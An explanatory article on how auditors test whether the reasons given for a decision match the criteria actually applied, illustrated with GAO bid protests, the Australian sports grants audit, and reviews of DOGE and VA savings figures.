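# Auditing whether the reasons given for a decision were the criteria actually applied

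## What does it mean for a stated reason to differ from the criterion applied?

Public bodies and companies often publish their rules for making a decision, and they usually give reasons afterwards. For example, a ministry might list the weights it will use to score grant applications, and an AI developer might specify which test results would lead it to hold back a new model. An audit can test whether the decision-maker used its published rules. This is a factual question about how the decision was made, and auditors answer it using files, calculations and interviews.

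A criterion is a factor, weight, formula or threshold for making a decision. Stated criteria are those the decision-maker says governed the decision, and applied criteria are those that actually determined the outcome. A mismatch is any difference between the two, intended or not. A pretext is a deliberate mismatch in which someone gives a reason to hide the real one.

Public auditors do much of this work. Most countries have a national audit office, which examines public spending and reports to the legislature. The American one is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does most of its work on the orders or at the request of Congress. It audits programmes and also rules on bid protests, which are complaints from companies that think an agency has wrongly given a federal contract to someone else. Inspectors general are separate from GAO. Each oversees a particular federal department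 or agency from within, with a staff of auditors and investigators.

GAO also writes *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which auditors call the Yellow Book. Federal, state and local auditors use it, and the 1994 edition notes that the Inspector General Act of 1978 requires inspectors general to follow it. The current edition applies to performance audits (audits of how a programme runs, not its accounts) that began on or after 15 December 2025.

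### One award, several explanations

Suppose a ministry has money for one project and publishes weights of 50% for need, 30% for readiness and 20% for value for money. Applicant A scores 80, 60 and 50 on these factors, and applicant B scores 60, 70 and 70. Under the published weights, A's total is 40 + 18 + 10 = 68 and B's is 30 + 21 + 14 = 65, but the ministry funds B.

Any of the following would explain the award.

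| What the ministry did | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the published rule correctly (A should win) | 68 | 65 |
| Swapped the weights of need and readiness | 64 | 67 |
| Mistyped B's need score as 70 | 68 | 70 |
| Ignored need and kept the other two weights | 28 | 35 |
| Required at least 55 on every factor, without announcing it | out | 65 |
| Gave B five extra points for an unlisted factor | 68 | 70 |

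An auditor cannot tell from the outcome alone which of these happened. The totals help a little, if the ministry kept them. Totals of 67 for B and 64 for A suggest swapped weights. Totals of 70 for B and 68 for A fit the typing error and the five-point favour equally well, though these are very different accusations to make against a ministry.

Recomputation means repeating a calculation from its source data by the stated method and comparing the results. Here it gives 68 to 65, which shows that the award does not follow from the published rule, but not why. To investigate why, the auditor needs a contemporaneous record, a document made when the ministry took the decision. The scores as each assessor first wrote them down would be ideal.

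An error is decisive if correcting it would change the decision. Had the typist entered B's need score as 65, the error would not have been decisive, because B's total would have come to 67.5 and A, the right applicant, would still have won. In this example, an error in B's need score is decisive only if it is larger than six points.

### Three questions to keep apart from this one

Whether B was the better project is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which are considerations that favour doing something, from motivating reasons, which are those for which a person actually does it. In its example, a Chancellor (finance minister) introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which counts in its favour, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because her husband's company sells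 low-sugar drinks. If she told the public that obesity was her reason, she would be giving them the wrong one, even if the policy was excellent.

GAO observes the same limit in bid protests. In *DAS Federal, LLC* (2026), the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) had chosen the contractor Precise, at $52.3 million, over DAS Federal, at $49.2 million, to run a training system for health-care inspectors. GAO upheld DAS's complaint about how CMS had evaluated its bid. But GAO does not rescore bids, and its ruling does not settle which firm would have done the job better.

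The reverse can also happen, when an agency publishes foolish weights and applies them faithfully. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, the Yellow Book's guidance on fieldwork, separates deficiencies in a control's design from deficiencies in its operation. A control with a deficient design would miss its objective even if staff operated it perfectly, while a control with a deficiency in operation is sound on paper but staff do not run it as designed. Foolish weights are a design problem, and a mismatch between the stated and applied criteria is usually a problem of operation.

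A stated reason can match the criterion applied even if the stated facts are false. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) described jumping into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The belief supplied his motivating reason, although he had no normative reason to jump. Similarly, if A exaggerated its need and the panel believed it, the panel still applied need at 50%, but to a false figure. Recomputation will catch the typing error, where the score sheet has 60 and the spreadsheet has 70, but it will not catch the exaggeration because it starts from the same false figure.

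A mismatch and bad faith can each occur without the other, but sincerity is harder to set aside because people who suspect a mismatch tend to suspect bad faith too. The official who mistyped B's score could honestly swear that she had followed the published weights. Conversely, a panel member might privately want A to win because a friend works there, yet apply the published rule correctly and get that result. There is no mismatch in his case, because his motive did not affect the decision. Auditors who see signs of fraud have to look further, but GAO leaves it to courts and other adjudicators to decide whether an act was fraud.

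The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes reasons that explain an action without favouring it or motivating anyone. The typing slip, for example, explains why B has the money, though it was nobody's reason for funding B. An applied criterion is therefore defined by what determined the outcome, regardless of what anyone had in mind.

### Kinds of mismatch

The simplest way for a stated reason to differ from the criterion applied is for the decision-maker to use an unlisted factor. Auditors of Australian sports grants and judges in a case about cancelled US energy grants both had to ask whether the way a place votes was such a factor. *DAS Federal* is a clearer example. CMS had told bidders that under "corporate experience" it would assess how similar their previous work was to the job on offer. Its evaluators then marked DAS down for leaving out a formal risk matrix and strategies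 for handling risks in the new programme, and for not tying its proposed metrics to the programme's performance indicators. Both criticisms concerned plans for the new job, although CMS had asked about past work, so DAS lost marks for following the instructions. GAO found that the evaluators had applied unstated criteria in both criticisms.

An agency may legitimately use a consideration missing from the published list if the stated criteria "reasonably and logically" encompass it. A published factor such as readiness surely covers whether an applicant has planning permission, but not which party holds the local seat. Many considerations between those two are arguable. DAS challenged six weaknesses as based on considerations outside the stated criteria, and GAO agreed about two. GAO rejected a similar complaint against the Air Force in *DarkStar Intelligence, LLC* (2026) because it found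 the evaluation consistent with the published terms.

People can also disagree about what the decision-maker stated. The law firm Pillsbury describes a protest by Markon against the Central Intelligence Agency. CIA officials had given companies oral instructions in one-on-one sessions but left them out of the final request for proposals. Markon complained that the agency then relied on those instructions to reject its proposed savings and adjust its costs sharply upward. GAO upheld the protest in December 2025, holding that the CIA had used unstated criteria even though officials had given the instructions orally.

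An agency may instead ignore a listed factor, or keep the factor's name but change what counts toward it. The National Law Review (2026) reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs kept past performance as a factor but limited which records it reviewed. GAO upheld part of a protest over this in June 2026. In *GAO Reminds Agencies that “Less Favorable” Doesn’t Mean “Ignored”*, the lawyer Perrone described the limit as a reasonable-sounding shortcut that did not match the published terms, and he saw no bad faith in it.

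A decision-maker can depart from the stated criteria by changing the standard from one applicant to the next, as well as by swapping the weights in a formula. *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency’s Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation*, a post on the legal blog SmallGovCon, covers a 2026 case in which the Defense Intelligence Agency evaluated bidders unequally. This sort of mismatch is easy to miss because a bidder who sees only its own file may find that the published rule was strictly applied. An auditor can detect the difference only by comparing files.

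A stated reason can also be an after-the-fact justification, which the decision-maker first produces once the decision is over. This is hard to deal with because the reason can be accurate about the applicants. When A complains, the ministry might reply that it preferred B's readiness and value for money, and B did score higher on both. But the panel may not have given those factors enough weight at the time to overcome A's lead on need.

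GAO will generally consider a late explanation that fills in unrecorded detail behind a conclusion the agency had already reached, provided that the explanation is credible and fits the contemporaneous record. It gives little weight to new judgments that an agency makes in response to a protest. CMS argued that its evaluators' real concern was the lack of concrete examples from DAS's past work. GAO discounted this argument because the evaluators had written a complaint about missing plans. A late reason may still be the true one, but an agency defending itself would have cause to offer it whether or not it was true.

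Miscalculation differs from the other cases because the officials meant to apply the right rule and believed they had. It still counts as a mismatch because A would have received funding if they had applied the published rule correctly.

### Mixed reasons

Decisions often have several causes, so a stated reason can be true but incomplete. It helps to ask what role any unstated factor played.

It may be the sole cause. The minister's office picks B from a list before anyone has scored anything, and the scores are decoration.

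An unstated criterion may be necessary to a decision but produce it only in combination with other criteria. The panel scores both applicants by the published rule and then adds five points for B's region, so B wins 70 to 68. Without those points, A would have won 68 to 65. B's merits also mattered, because if B had scored 62 under the published rule, the same five points would have left it one point behind A. An accurate report would say that region changed the outcome but did not decide it alone.

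A departure from the rule may also be one of several causes, each sufficient to produce the outcome. Suppose the panel both swaps the weights and adds the five points, so that B wins 72 to 64. B would still win 67 to 64 without the five points, and 70 to 68 if the published weights were restored but the five points were left in. The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it, and neither departure meets that test. An auditor who corrected them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though A wins by three points when both are corrected. When a file contains more than one departure, the auditor has to test combinations.

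All of this assumes a calculation that someone can redo, and CMS had none. Its selecting official weighed confidence ratings ("high" or "some") against price and judged Precise worth the extra $3.2 million. In such cases GAO asks only whether there is a reasonable possibility that the errors harmed the protester, and it resolves doubts in the protester's favour. That is much weaker than showing a decisive error, but it may be the most that anyone can show when the stated criterion is a judgment about best value.

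### The parts of an audit finding

Under GAO's *Requirements*, the Yellow Book's text on evidence and findings, an audit finding has up to four elements: criteria, condition, cause and effect. The criteria are what the auditor measures against, such as a law, a contract or a performance standard. In an audit of stated reasons, they are the decision-maker's stated criteria. The condition is the situation the auditor finds, so the applied criteria belong there despite their name. The cause is whatever explains the gap between criteria and condition, not the ministry's reason for preferring B. The effect is the consequence of that gap.

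In the swapped-weights example, the criteria are weights of 50, 30 and 20, and the condition is that weights of 30, 50 and 20 were applied. The effect is that B received the money that should have gone to A under the criteria. The cause might be a spreadsheet left over from last year's round or an instruction from the minister's office, since either could produce the same condition.

Auditors do not always need all four elements of a finding. The number they develop depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. *Audit Findings*, a Graduate School USA training text for government auditors, includes findings that only compare condition with criteria, and others that add only the effect. An auditor can therefore confidently report a mismatch without knowing what caused it. Whether the stated reason was a pretext is a question about cause. GAO suggests that auditors consider whether the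 evidence makes a reasonable and convincing case that the cause they name is the key factor, and it warns that poor performance often has multiple causes.

Sometimes the records will not support even the condition. If the ministry kept only the winner's name, the auditor cannot rule out any explanation in the table. Auditors who judge their evidence insufficient should not base a finding on it. They can look for corroboration elsewhere, narrow the question, or explain the uncertainty in their report. GAO also expects them to consider whether the gap comes from weak internal controls and could itself be the basis of a finding. The auditor may then report that the ministry cannot show how it chose B. This finding concerns the ministry's record-keeping and does not establish that the ministry departed from its published weights.

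## How do auditors reconstruct the criteria that were used?

Auditors work backwards through the decision-maker's files. They establish the exact wording of the stated criteria and collect the documents officials produced while deciding. They work out who had which document on which day, and compare the awards with the ranking the published rule produced. They also question the people who took part, and show them the draft findings before publishing.

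An Australian audit of sports grants used all of these steps. In August 2018 Sport Australia, a federal agency, opened applications for the Community Sport Infrastructure Grant Program, which paid for facilities such as lighting and changing rooms at local clubs. It received 2,056 applications seeking almost A$397 million. The sports minister, Bridget McKenzie, awarded 684 grants worth A$100 million in three rounds between December 2018 and April 2019, shortly before a federal election. One grant went to a bowling club, where a Liberal Party candidate who was not a member of parliament presented the cheque. The opposition's legal affairs spokesman asked the Auditor-General to investigate, which led to the Australian National Audit Office's *Award of Funding under the Community Sport Infrastructure Program* (2020).

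### Fixing the stated criteria

An auditor needs the exact text of the criteria and its date, because officials under criticism may describe their rules more loosely than they wrote them. Sport Australia's guidelines, published on 2 August 2018, weighted community participation at 50%, community need at 25%, and project design and delivery at 25%. Sport Australia did not revise them when the government added money for second and third rounds, so the same text governed all 684 awards.

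The guidelines also laid down a sequence. Staff would check that each application was eligible and score it, a panel would review the results, the agency's board would endorse a list, and the minister would decide. (The auditors could find no legal authority for McKenzie to make the awards at all, but that is a separate question from which criteria she used.)

Two clauses left some room to depart from the published criteria. One allowed for "other factors" in approving funding. The other let the government consider further projects if new issues or unmet priorities emerged after the assessment, although the criteria were still expected to apply. McKenzie's office later relied on both clauses. Auditors should note such clauses at the start, since a defence is likely to rest on them.

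Sport Australia's staff scored each eligible application from 0 to 5 on a set of sub-criteria, then applied the published weights to get a total out of 100. The auditors calculated that if the minister had funded applications in order of score, the money for all three rounds would have run out at a score of 74.

### Collecting the records

Sport Australia's grants software held the eligibility checks and the scores, but not the assessors' reasons for them. The auditors found evidence of the role of the minister, McKenzie, elsewhere. Her advisers used email accounts belonging to two government departments, so the auditors obtained the emails from those departments. They got the ministerial briefings from the Department of Health, whose system carried Sport Australia's advice to the minister. They also used their statutory powers to obtain documents and sworn testimony from two key people in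 McKenzie's office. The audit cost A$615,000.

The most useful document was a spreadsheet that McKenzie's office had made from Sport Australia's list of applications. The office added columns headed "Successful" and "Electorate status", and coloured each electorate (constituency) by the party that held it: red for Labor, blue for the Liberals, green for the Nationals and orange for independents. It made at least 28 versions, according to the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Administration of Sports Grants* (2021). The last version alone would have shown only who won, but by comparing versions, the auditors could see projects move on and off the approved list, sometimes within hours, with no record of what had changed.

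On 20 November 2018, the office also recorded that it had identified 705 projects in "marginal" and "targeted" seats. The governing Coalition of Liberals and Nationals held the 30 marginal seats by narrow margins and hoped to win the 17 targeted seats, which Labor or independents held. Staff removed projects scoring below 60, along with some other "outliers", and consulted members of parliament "with a priority on marginal and target seats". They then drew up a list of 196 projects to fund. The audit would have had a much weaker case without this record, which was made at the time and documents a criterion that is not in the guidelines.

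### Working out who had what, and when

By late November there were two competing lists. Dates help show which could have influenced the decision. The events of the first round were as follows.

| Date (2018) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 September | Minister's office obtains a list of applications |
| 2 October | Office obtains a list showing each project's electorate |
| 8 November | Office obtains draft scores, the day before the panel meets |
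| 17 November | Sport Australia's board finishes endorsing 426 applications |
| 20 November | Office records its own approach and its list of 196 |
| 5 December | Office sends Sport Australia a list of 236 projects |
| 7 December | Sport Australia formally recommends 221 projects |
| 11 December | McKenzie approves the briefing |
| 21 December | Her chief of staff confirms a final list of 224 |

Sport Australia's 221 recommendations of 7 December appear to be independent advice when read without the list that the minister's office had sent two days earlier. The auditors compared the two line by line and found that 130 of the recommended projects were on the board's list, 89 had come from the minister's office without going through the published process, and two had gone through the published process but were not the office's choices. Sport Australia never sent McKenzie the board's list of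 426 projects, and its briefing did not mention that the list had changed.

Sport Australia told the auditors that its chief executive and board had not known that the endorsed list never went to the minister. The New Daily (2020) reported that the chief executive told senators she knew the minister's office had its own assessment process but did not see the colour-coded spreadsheet until April 2019. Auditors who relied on interviews with the agency's most senior people could have missed what happened.

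In the second round, Sport Australia lodged a briefing with 204 recommendations on 25 January 2019 and withdrew it within 20 minutes, after Minister McKenzie's office warned of a late change. On the next business day, the office sent its own list of 236 projects. Sport Australia rewrote its list to match, but this time it told the minister in the briefing that the list reflected her amendments. In the third round, Sport Australia used its own scores to recommend 245 projects. The minister approved a replacement list of 228, only 61 of which Sport Australia had recommended.

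In every round, the office told Sport Australia which applications would succeed before the agency gave any written advice. This is the best evidence that the second process drove the awards, since advice given after a choice cannot have produced it. The scores still played some part. The office had them from 8 November and set a minimum score of 60 for its first list, although McKenzie later funded projects that scored as low as 50 in the first round and 39 in the third.

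### Comparing the ranking with the awards

The number of awards that Sport Australia had not recommended depends on which recommendations one uses. The Australian National Audit Office gives figures for both the formal briefings and the lists that the agency had drawn up from its own scores.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants awarded | 224 | 232 | 228 |
| Not recommended in the formal briefing | 9 (4%) | 124 (53%) | 167 (73%) |
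| Not on Sport Australia's own list | 91 (41%) | 162 (70%) | 167 (73%) |

The last row is the better measure because it uses Sport Australia's lists without any changes made to match the choices of the minister's office. In the formal briefings, the minister seems to follow Sport Australia's advice almost perfectly in the first round and much less closely by the third. Most of that change comes from Sport Australia, which altered its advice to match her choices in the first round and had stopped doing so by the third.

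Sport Australia's own list also departed somewhat from the published rule. The minister's office had asked for 400 to 500 grants, and there were too few high-scoring small projects to reach that number. Sport Australia therefore ranked applications separately within three bands of grant size, although the guidelines did not provide for this. On the board's list, a small project needed a score of about 61 and a large one needed 83. The agency also planned to limit each organisation to one grant, another unpublished criterion. The auditors therefore also compared projects' scores with the cut-off of 74, which did not depend on the agency's list. They found that 417 of the 684 funded projects, or 61%, had scored below it, while 125 projects with scores of 80 or more received nothing.

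These figures show that the published ranking did not determine the awards. To find out what did, the auditors looked at where the lower-scoring projects were. In the office's list of 20 November, 62 of the 114 projects in marginal and targeted seats had scored below 80, compared with 14 of the 82 projects elsewhere. About one in six of all the projects in marginal and targeted seats made the list, compared with one in fifteen of the rest. In effect, the office had accepted lower scores for projects in marginal and targeted seats.

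The auditors then compared the money each group of seats received with what it would have received if the awards had followed the scores.

| Electorates | By score (A$ million) | Awarded (A$ million) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and fairly safe Coalition seats | 40.1 | 34.4 | −14% |
| Marginal Coalition seats | 25.8 | 28.0 | +9% |
| Seats the Coalition was targeting | 9.2 | 13.0 | +41% |

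The targeted seats received 79 grants, where the scores would have given them 54. This matches the approach that the office had written down, and the match is more persuasive than either the document or the figures would be alone. (Testing for such a pattern when nobody has written the criterion down is a job for statistics.)

The auditors report that 71% of the 417 low-scoring awards went to Coalition or targeted seats. But their other figures imply that those seats received about 71% of all awards, so low-scoring projects were no more concentrated there than other funded projects.

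The gains in marginal and targeted seats also come to only about A$6 million out of A$100 million, so the type of seat explains only part of what happened. A preference for small grants explains another part. The average award was A$146,598, whereas funding by score would have produced 453 grants averaging A$221,068. Much remains unexplained. In Braddon, a targeted seat, the highest-ranked application scored 93 and never received funding, though lower-scoring ones nearby did. Seven unsuccessful applicants across the country had scored 90 or more and met every sub-criterion, and five of them were in marginal or targeted seats. The auditors also told the Australian Senate committee that they found no clear and direct relationship between representations from local members of parliament and the awards.

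The audit's main conclusion is therefore that the office's assessment "predominantly informed" the minister's decisions. This conclusion is not meant to explain each award.

### The minister's defence and the auditors' answer

McKenzie's former chief of staff, whom the audit does not name, said in sworn evidence in September 2019 that the office had wanted a spread of projects that people would see as fair. The chief of staff also said the office had been sensitive to accusations of pork-barrelling, the use of public money to win votes.

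The chief of staff supplied figures to support this, and the auditors repeated the calculation for all three rounds. Coalition seats had 66% of the projects that Sport Australia's assessors favoured but 60% of those McKenzie approved, while Labor's share rose from 26% to 35%. Her choices therefore helped Labor seats when counted by party. But party totals cannot show a shift from safe Coalition seats to marginal ones, and the office had sorted seats by how winnable they were as well as by party.

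The office's second defence was the clause about "other factors". The chief of staff gave the auditors a document listing 14 of them. None was in the published guidelines, and a senior adviser confirmed that the office had kept no record of how it applied them to the 1,941 eligible applications. The auditors received the document months after the last award, so it could not show which factors the office had used at the time.

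Some of the explanations could be checked against other evidence. Facilities for women were a stated focus of the programme, yet 34% of applications that promised to address gender inequality succeeded, compared with 35% of those that made no such promise. The office also said it had considered turning down clubs that had money from elsewhere, which contradicted Sport Australia's published guidelines, since these promised such clubs higher scores. During the first two rounds, the office did not have the application forms or the scores on each criterion. The adviser testified that he or she had requested them in November 2018, but Sport Australia found no record of a request for the criterion scores and dated the first request for the forms to March 2019.

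Before publishing, the auditors sent the proposed report to Sport Australia, McKenzie and the two advisers, and extracts to others. This step gives people a chance to correct errors or produce documents the auditors missed. Sport Australia accepted the three recommendations addressed to it and attributed its problems partly to a short timetable and limited resources.

McKenzie told the Australian Senate committee that she had broken no rules, and that her discretion had produced a fairer geographical spread and brought money to more clubs. She said she had sought the views of local members because volunteer-run clubs were competing with councils that employed professional grant writers. The claim about more clubs is correct, since funding by score would have produced 231 fewer grants. This may well have been one of her reasons, but it is incomplete because it does not account for the priority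 her office gave to certain seats. Brian Boyd, speaking for the auditors, told the committee that without recorded reasons, this documented priority was the only explanation they could see.

### What later inquiries and rule changes did

The prime minister, Scott Morrison, asked the head of his department, Philip Gaetjens, whether McKenzie had breached ministerial standards. The Conversation noted that Gaetjens had once been Morrison's chief of staff. Gaetjens found "significant shortcomings" in her decision-making but no breach of the standard on fairness, and he did not accept that politics had been the main factor. He did find that she had failed to declare her membership of two organisations, one of which received a grant. She resigned from the ministry in February 2020 over that conflict of interest.

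Gaetjens and the auditors reached different answers partly because they looked at different evidence. According to Government News, Gaetjens admitted that he had not seen the 28 spreadsheets or 136 emails between McKenzie's office and Morrison's, and that he had counted projects instead of dollars. Boyd pointed out that the minister's office had itself been tracking the dollars going to each electorate and party. Gaetjens also held that McKenzie never saw the colour-coded spreadsheet, according to The Canberra Times. If so, that bears more on her personal intent than on which criteria were applied, since her staff used the spreadsheet to pick the projects she approved.

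The Senate committee, on which opposition and Green senators outnumbered the government's, reported in March 2021 that the minister and her office had used the programme for political advantage. A minority report called the programme an outstanding success. In new evidence, the Auditor-General told the committee that staff had made 11 changes to the third-round list after McKenzie signed it, adding a net A$2.8 million in grants. McKenzie replied that she had not known of the changes and did not know who had made them. An auditor who treated the signed briefing as the final decision would have used the wrong list.

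Sport Australia changed its software so that assessors cannot submit a score without giving reasons, and began requiring everyone who designs or oversees a funding programme to declare whether they have a conflict of interest. Both changes are sensible, but neither addresses the main gap, which was in the minister's records. Australia's general grant rules require ministers to obtain written advice before deciding and to record the basis for an approval, but they did not cover McKenzie because Sport Australia is a separate legal body. The auditors recommended closing this gap in the rules, but the Department of Finance "noted" the recommendation as a matter for the government. In May 2026 the Australian Government (2026) also "noted" all nine of the Senate committee's recommendations, saying that too much time had passed for a substantive response.

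### What a clean finding rests on

GAO found that some grant programmes at the US Department of the Interior did not use criteria to evaluate applications. An auditor of such a programme has no official ranking to compare with the awards. If the programme had announced criteria, its failure to use them is already a mismatch between the stated and actual basis for the awards. If it had announced none, the fault is in the programme's design, and there are no stated criteria to check the awards against.

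The inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached the opposite conclusion in 2026, finding that the agency had effective controls over how it selected recipients of its Community Change Grants. Controls are checks that make officials follow the published process, such as a second reviewer or a rule that officials must explain any departure from the ranking. Effective controls give an auditor good reason to expect that the awards followed the criteria, but this is still an inference from the process. Recomputing the scores and tracing individual awards would test it more directly.

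In the Australian case, the auditors could easily have wrongly concluded that the programme was well run if they had examined only Sport Australia's score sheets and the first-round briefing. Those records accurately showed that staff had scored every eligible application on the published criteria and that the minister had accepted 215 of the agency's 221 recommendations. The auditors discovered the parallel assessment because they also obtained the earlier list and the emails from the minister's office.

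A clean finding is therefore only as reliable as the search behind it. The auditors need to have looked where a second process would have left traces, including the offices of people who could overrule the scorers. They also need the ranking as it stood before anyone senior saw it, and an explanation recorded at the time for each award that departs from it. If they examined only a sample, the finding is weaker for the awards outside it. Even a thorough search cannot rule out an unrecorded telephone instruction, although one that changed who won would usually show up somewhere in the awards.

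## How do auditors find calculation errors and undisclosed changes of method?

Comparing a ranking with the awards, as the Australian auditors did, is useful only if officials calculated the ranking correctly. Auditors can check this by recalculating the ranking, and they can do the same for any published figure with a stated method.

The auditor first writes the stated method as a formula, defining each term precisely enough that two people would get the same answer. The auditor then applies the formula to source data, preferably records that someone else keeps for another purpose. Each item either matches the published figure, differs from it, or can't be checked because data are missing. Finally, the auditor looks for the cause of any differences, often by testing whether another formula reproduces the published figures.

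GAO did this on a large scale in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026). DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a White House body that President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut federal spending. Its "Wall of Receipts" web page listed contracts, grants and leases that DOGE said the government had terminated, with the claimed savings from each. The claimed savings from these three categories totaled about $110 billion.

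### Writing the formula and finding the data

The page defined savings as a contract's total value minus the amount currently obligated. Total value is the most the government could spend on the contract, including optional extensions. Obligated money is what the government has legally committed so far. Because obligations change over the life of a contract, GAO interpreted "currently" as the day DOGE reported the termination.

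Suppose a contract is worth up to $10 million, with $6 million obligated. Under the stated method, terminating it saves $4 million. Suppose instead that the agency keeps the contract but cuts its total value by $3 million and deobligates (takes back) $1 million. DOGE probably counted the cut in value if the page lists savings of $3 million, and the deobligation if it lists $1 million. A figure of $2.5 million fits none of these methods.

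GAO's source data came from the Federal Procurement Data System, where agencies must record their contracts. But the Wall of Receipts gave no contract number or other identifier for 3,751 of the 13,476 contracts, including all 3,506 from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). GAO had downloaded the USAID details before they disappeared from the page in March 2025, and it used them to match 1,864 of those contracts. It identified another 31 from their descriptions. DOGE kept no archive of its changes to the page, so GAO began saving the data daily.

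### What the recomputation found

| Result for each contract | Contracts | Claimed savings ($ billion) | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated method gives DOGE's figure | 7,710 | 16.8 | 27.5% |
| Another calculation gives DOGE's figure | 1,431 | 12.7 | 20.8% |
| GAO could not determine the method | 2,479 | 24.3 | 39.8% |
| GAO could not find the contract | 1,856 | 7.2 | 11.8% |

GAO combines the two middle rows and reports that DOGE did not follow its stated method for 3,910 contracts, or 61% of the savings. But GAO found a calculation that matches DOGE's figures for only 1,431 of them. DOGE may have used a third formula for the others, or applied the stated one to bad data. The method is unknown for $31.5 billion, just over half of the claimed savings, including the contracts GAO could not find.

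The share of dollars is a better guide than the share of contracts to whether DOGE used its stated method. The method fits 57% of contracts, which is higher than its share of dollars, but DOGE claimed no savings on 5,812 contracts. A match at zero is weak evidence because the stated formula gives zero whenever the government has already obligated a contract's full value, and the other formulas give zero whenever the agency made no cut. GAO's figures for contracts do not separate out these matches.

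A match to the dollar can also be ambiguous. DOGE claimed savings of $28,377,949 on a financial management contract for a defence agency, and the contract's total value fell by exactly that amount. This fits the second method, but it would also fit the stated formula if the agency removed all the work it had not yet funded, because the cut would then equal total value minus obligations. Auditors can tell which formula DOGE used only from contracts for which the two give different answers.

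To trace the differences, GAO examined the files of 21 contracts at the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion in savings on these contracts, but GAO found deobligations of only $77.8 million. Most of the rest came from cuts to what agencies might have spent in future, which the agencies can reverse. For example, DOGE claimed $4 billion on an Air Force computing contract, but the Air Force had cut the contract's total value by $3.75 billion. Contracting officials could not explain the difference, and one said the Air Force could raise the limit again if it needed to.

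DOGE also claimed $21,612,519 on an Air Force cloud-services contract from which the Air Force had deobligated nothing. The Air Force had deobligated exactly that amount from a different contract in the sample. Someone may have credited one contract with money from the other, although GAO does not draw that conclusion and the two contracts may be related.

GAO also found no recorded termination for 2,503 of the listed contracts, which accounted for $27.4 billion of the claimed savings. The count somewhat overstates the problem because USAID lost so many staff that it never recorded thousands of its terminations.

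### Grants and leases

GAO could not apply the stated formula to grants because the official spending database, USAspending.gov, does not give a grant's total value. It tried three substitutes: obligations minus money paid out, total funding minus obligations, and total funding minus money paid out. Together, these reproduced DOGE's figure for 2,334 of 15,887 grants, which accounted for about 4% of the $49.2 billion in claimed grant savings.

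The other 96% is unverified but not necessarily wrong. About half of the claimed savings came from grants that GAO could not find in the database. For most of the rest, GAO found the grant, but none of GAO's formulas produced DOGE's figure. The correct figures might be higher or lower.

The lease savings were easier to check. DOGE's page listed 264 leases with total savings of $113 million, but the savings listed for each lease add up to only $53.5 million. The page gave no method for calculating lease savings, so GAO used one from the General Services Administration, which manages federal offices, and multiplied the number of days cut from each lease by the daily rent. This reproduced most of DOGE's figures.

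GAO then looked for savings that did not belong on the list. The General Services Administration had already begun ending 108 of the leases before DOGE existed, which accounted for $15.3 million. Another $7.3 million came from leases that were still active and from figures higher than the agency's own. GAO put the total overstatement at $81.1 million. (The parts add up to $82.1 million, perhaps because some leases fall under two headings.)

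### What GAO could not settle

GAO used the formulas to work out DOGE's method and did not try to calculate what the government had actually saved. It says it cannot tell from these databases alone whether the reported savings are too high or too low. Its sample of contracts was also too selective to represent the rest. DOGE never answered GAO's questions, so GAO could not learn from staff which formula they had used or why.

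GAO's only recommendation was that the page prominently display the known problems with its data. *DOGE 'Wall of Receipts' padded figures, included baseless claims* reports that the White House did not tell FedScoop whether it would comply.

Following the stated formula would not have made the savings real either, because it leaves out the cost of settling with contractors and assumes that the government would otherwise have spent the maximum. GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security also used the most it could have spent when it estimated that its terminations could avoid $10.5 billion in costs, ExecutiveGov reported in September 2026. About 95% of that estimate came from 30 technology contracts, and MeriTalk reported that the department had since committed more than $1.7 billion to meeting the same needs through other contracts. An auditor who recomputes a figure like this one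 can confirm the arithmetic without discovering that the figure is a poor measure of savings.

### The Veterans Affairs figures

In May 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told Congress that it had terminated 446 contract actions (contracts and orders) worth a combined $120.9 billion. That total should have looked wrong, because two months earlier, in *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025), VA had valued all of its nearly 90,000 contracts at just over $67 billion. Auditors often begin with a rough comparison like this because it can expose a large error before they open any files.

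VA's inspector general checked the list and published the results in September 2026. According to Military Times, 357 of the 446 actions were terminations still in effect, VA had reversed 11 others, and 78 had never happened. VA had valued 16 of the actions at $1 billion or more, but none was worth over $150 million. It had listed one contract worth about $74 million at more than $21 billion.

A contracting official blamed a dashboard that VA used to track terminated contracts, which had miscalculated their values. Another official said some of the staff involved did not understand contracting terms.

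VA's next list, in July 2025, gave a more plausible total of $1.4 billion, but its count of contracts was worse. VA said it had terminated, or was terminating, 1,667 contracts. The inspector general could confirm only 366, including 17 that VA later reinstated. Most of the others were supply orders for items such as prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a blog post about the review, says these orders had ended normally. It quotes an official who told the inspector general that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended". If that is right, the July list was wrong because someone had changed what counted as a termination, and fixing the dashboard would not have corrected the count.

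Across all the lists, the inspector general found 435 lasting terminations of contracts worth about $1.1 billion in total. That figure is the contracts' full value, including money VA had already paid, and does not account for settlement costs. VA's press secretary was therefore wrong to respond that the review confirmed savings of more than $1 billion. VA itself had distinguished contract value from savings in March 2025, when it announced cancellations worth about $1.8 billion and said they would free up about $900 million after subtracting money already spent.

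VA sent Congress a corrected list in April 2026, three months after the inspector general briefed it on the errors. The inspector general did not check the new list and made no recommendations.

### Figures are not reasons

Both reviews test published figures, but neither establishes why the government terminated a particular contract. A VA spokesman quoted in Military.com's *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts While Keeping Congress Mostly in the Dark* (2025) said that VA would typically cancel contracts that were wasteful, duplicative or for work its own staff could do, and would keep those that directly supported veterans. Even an accurate list of terminated contracts and their values would not show whether VA had applied these criteria.

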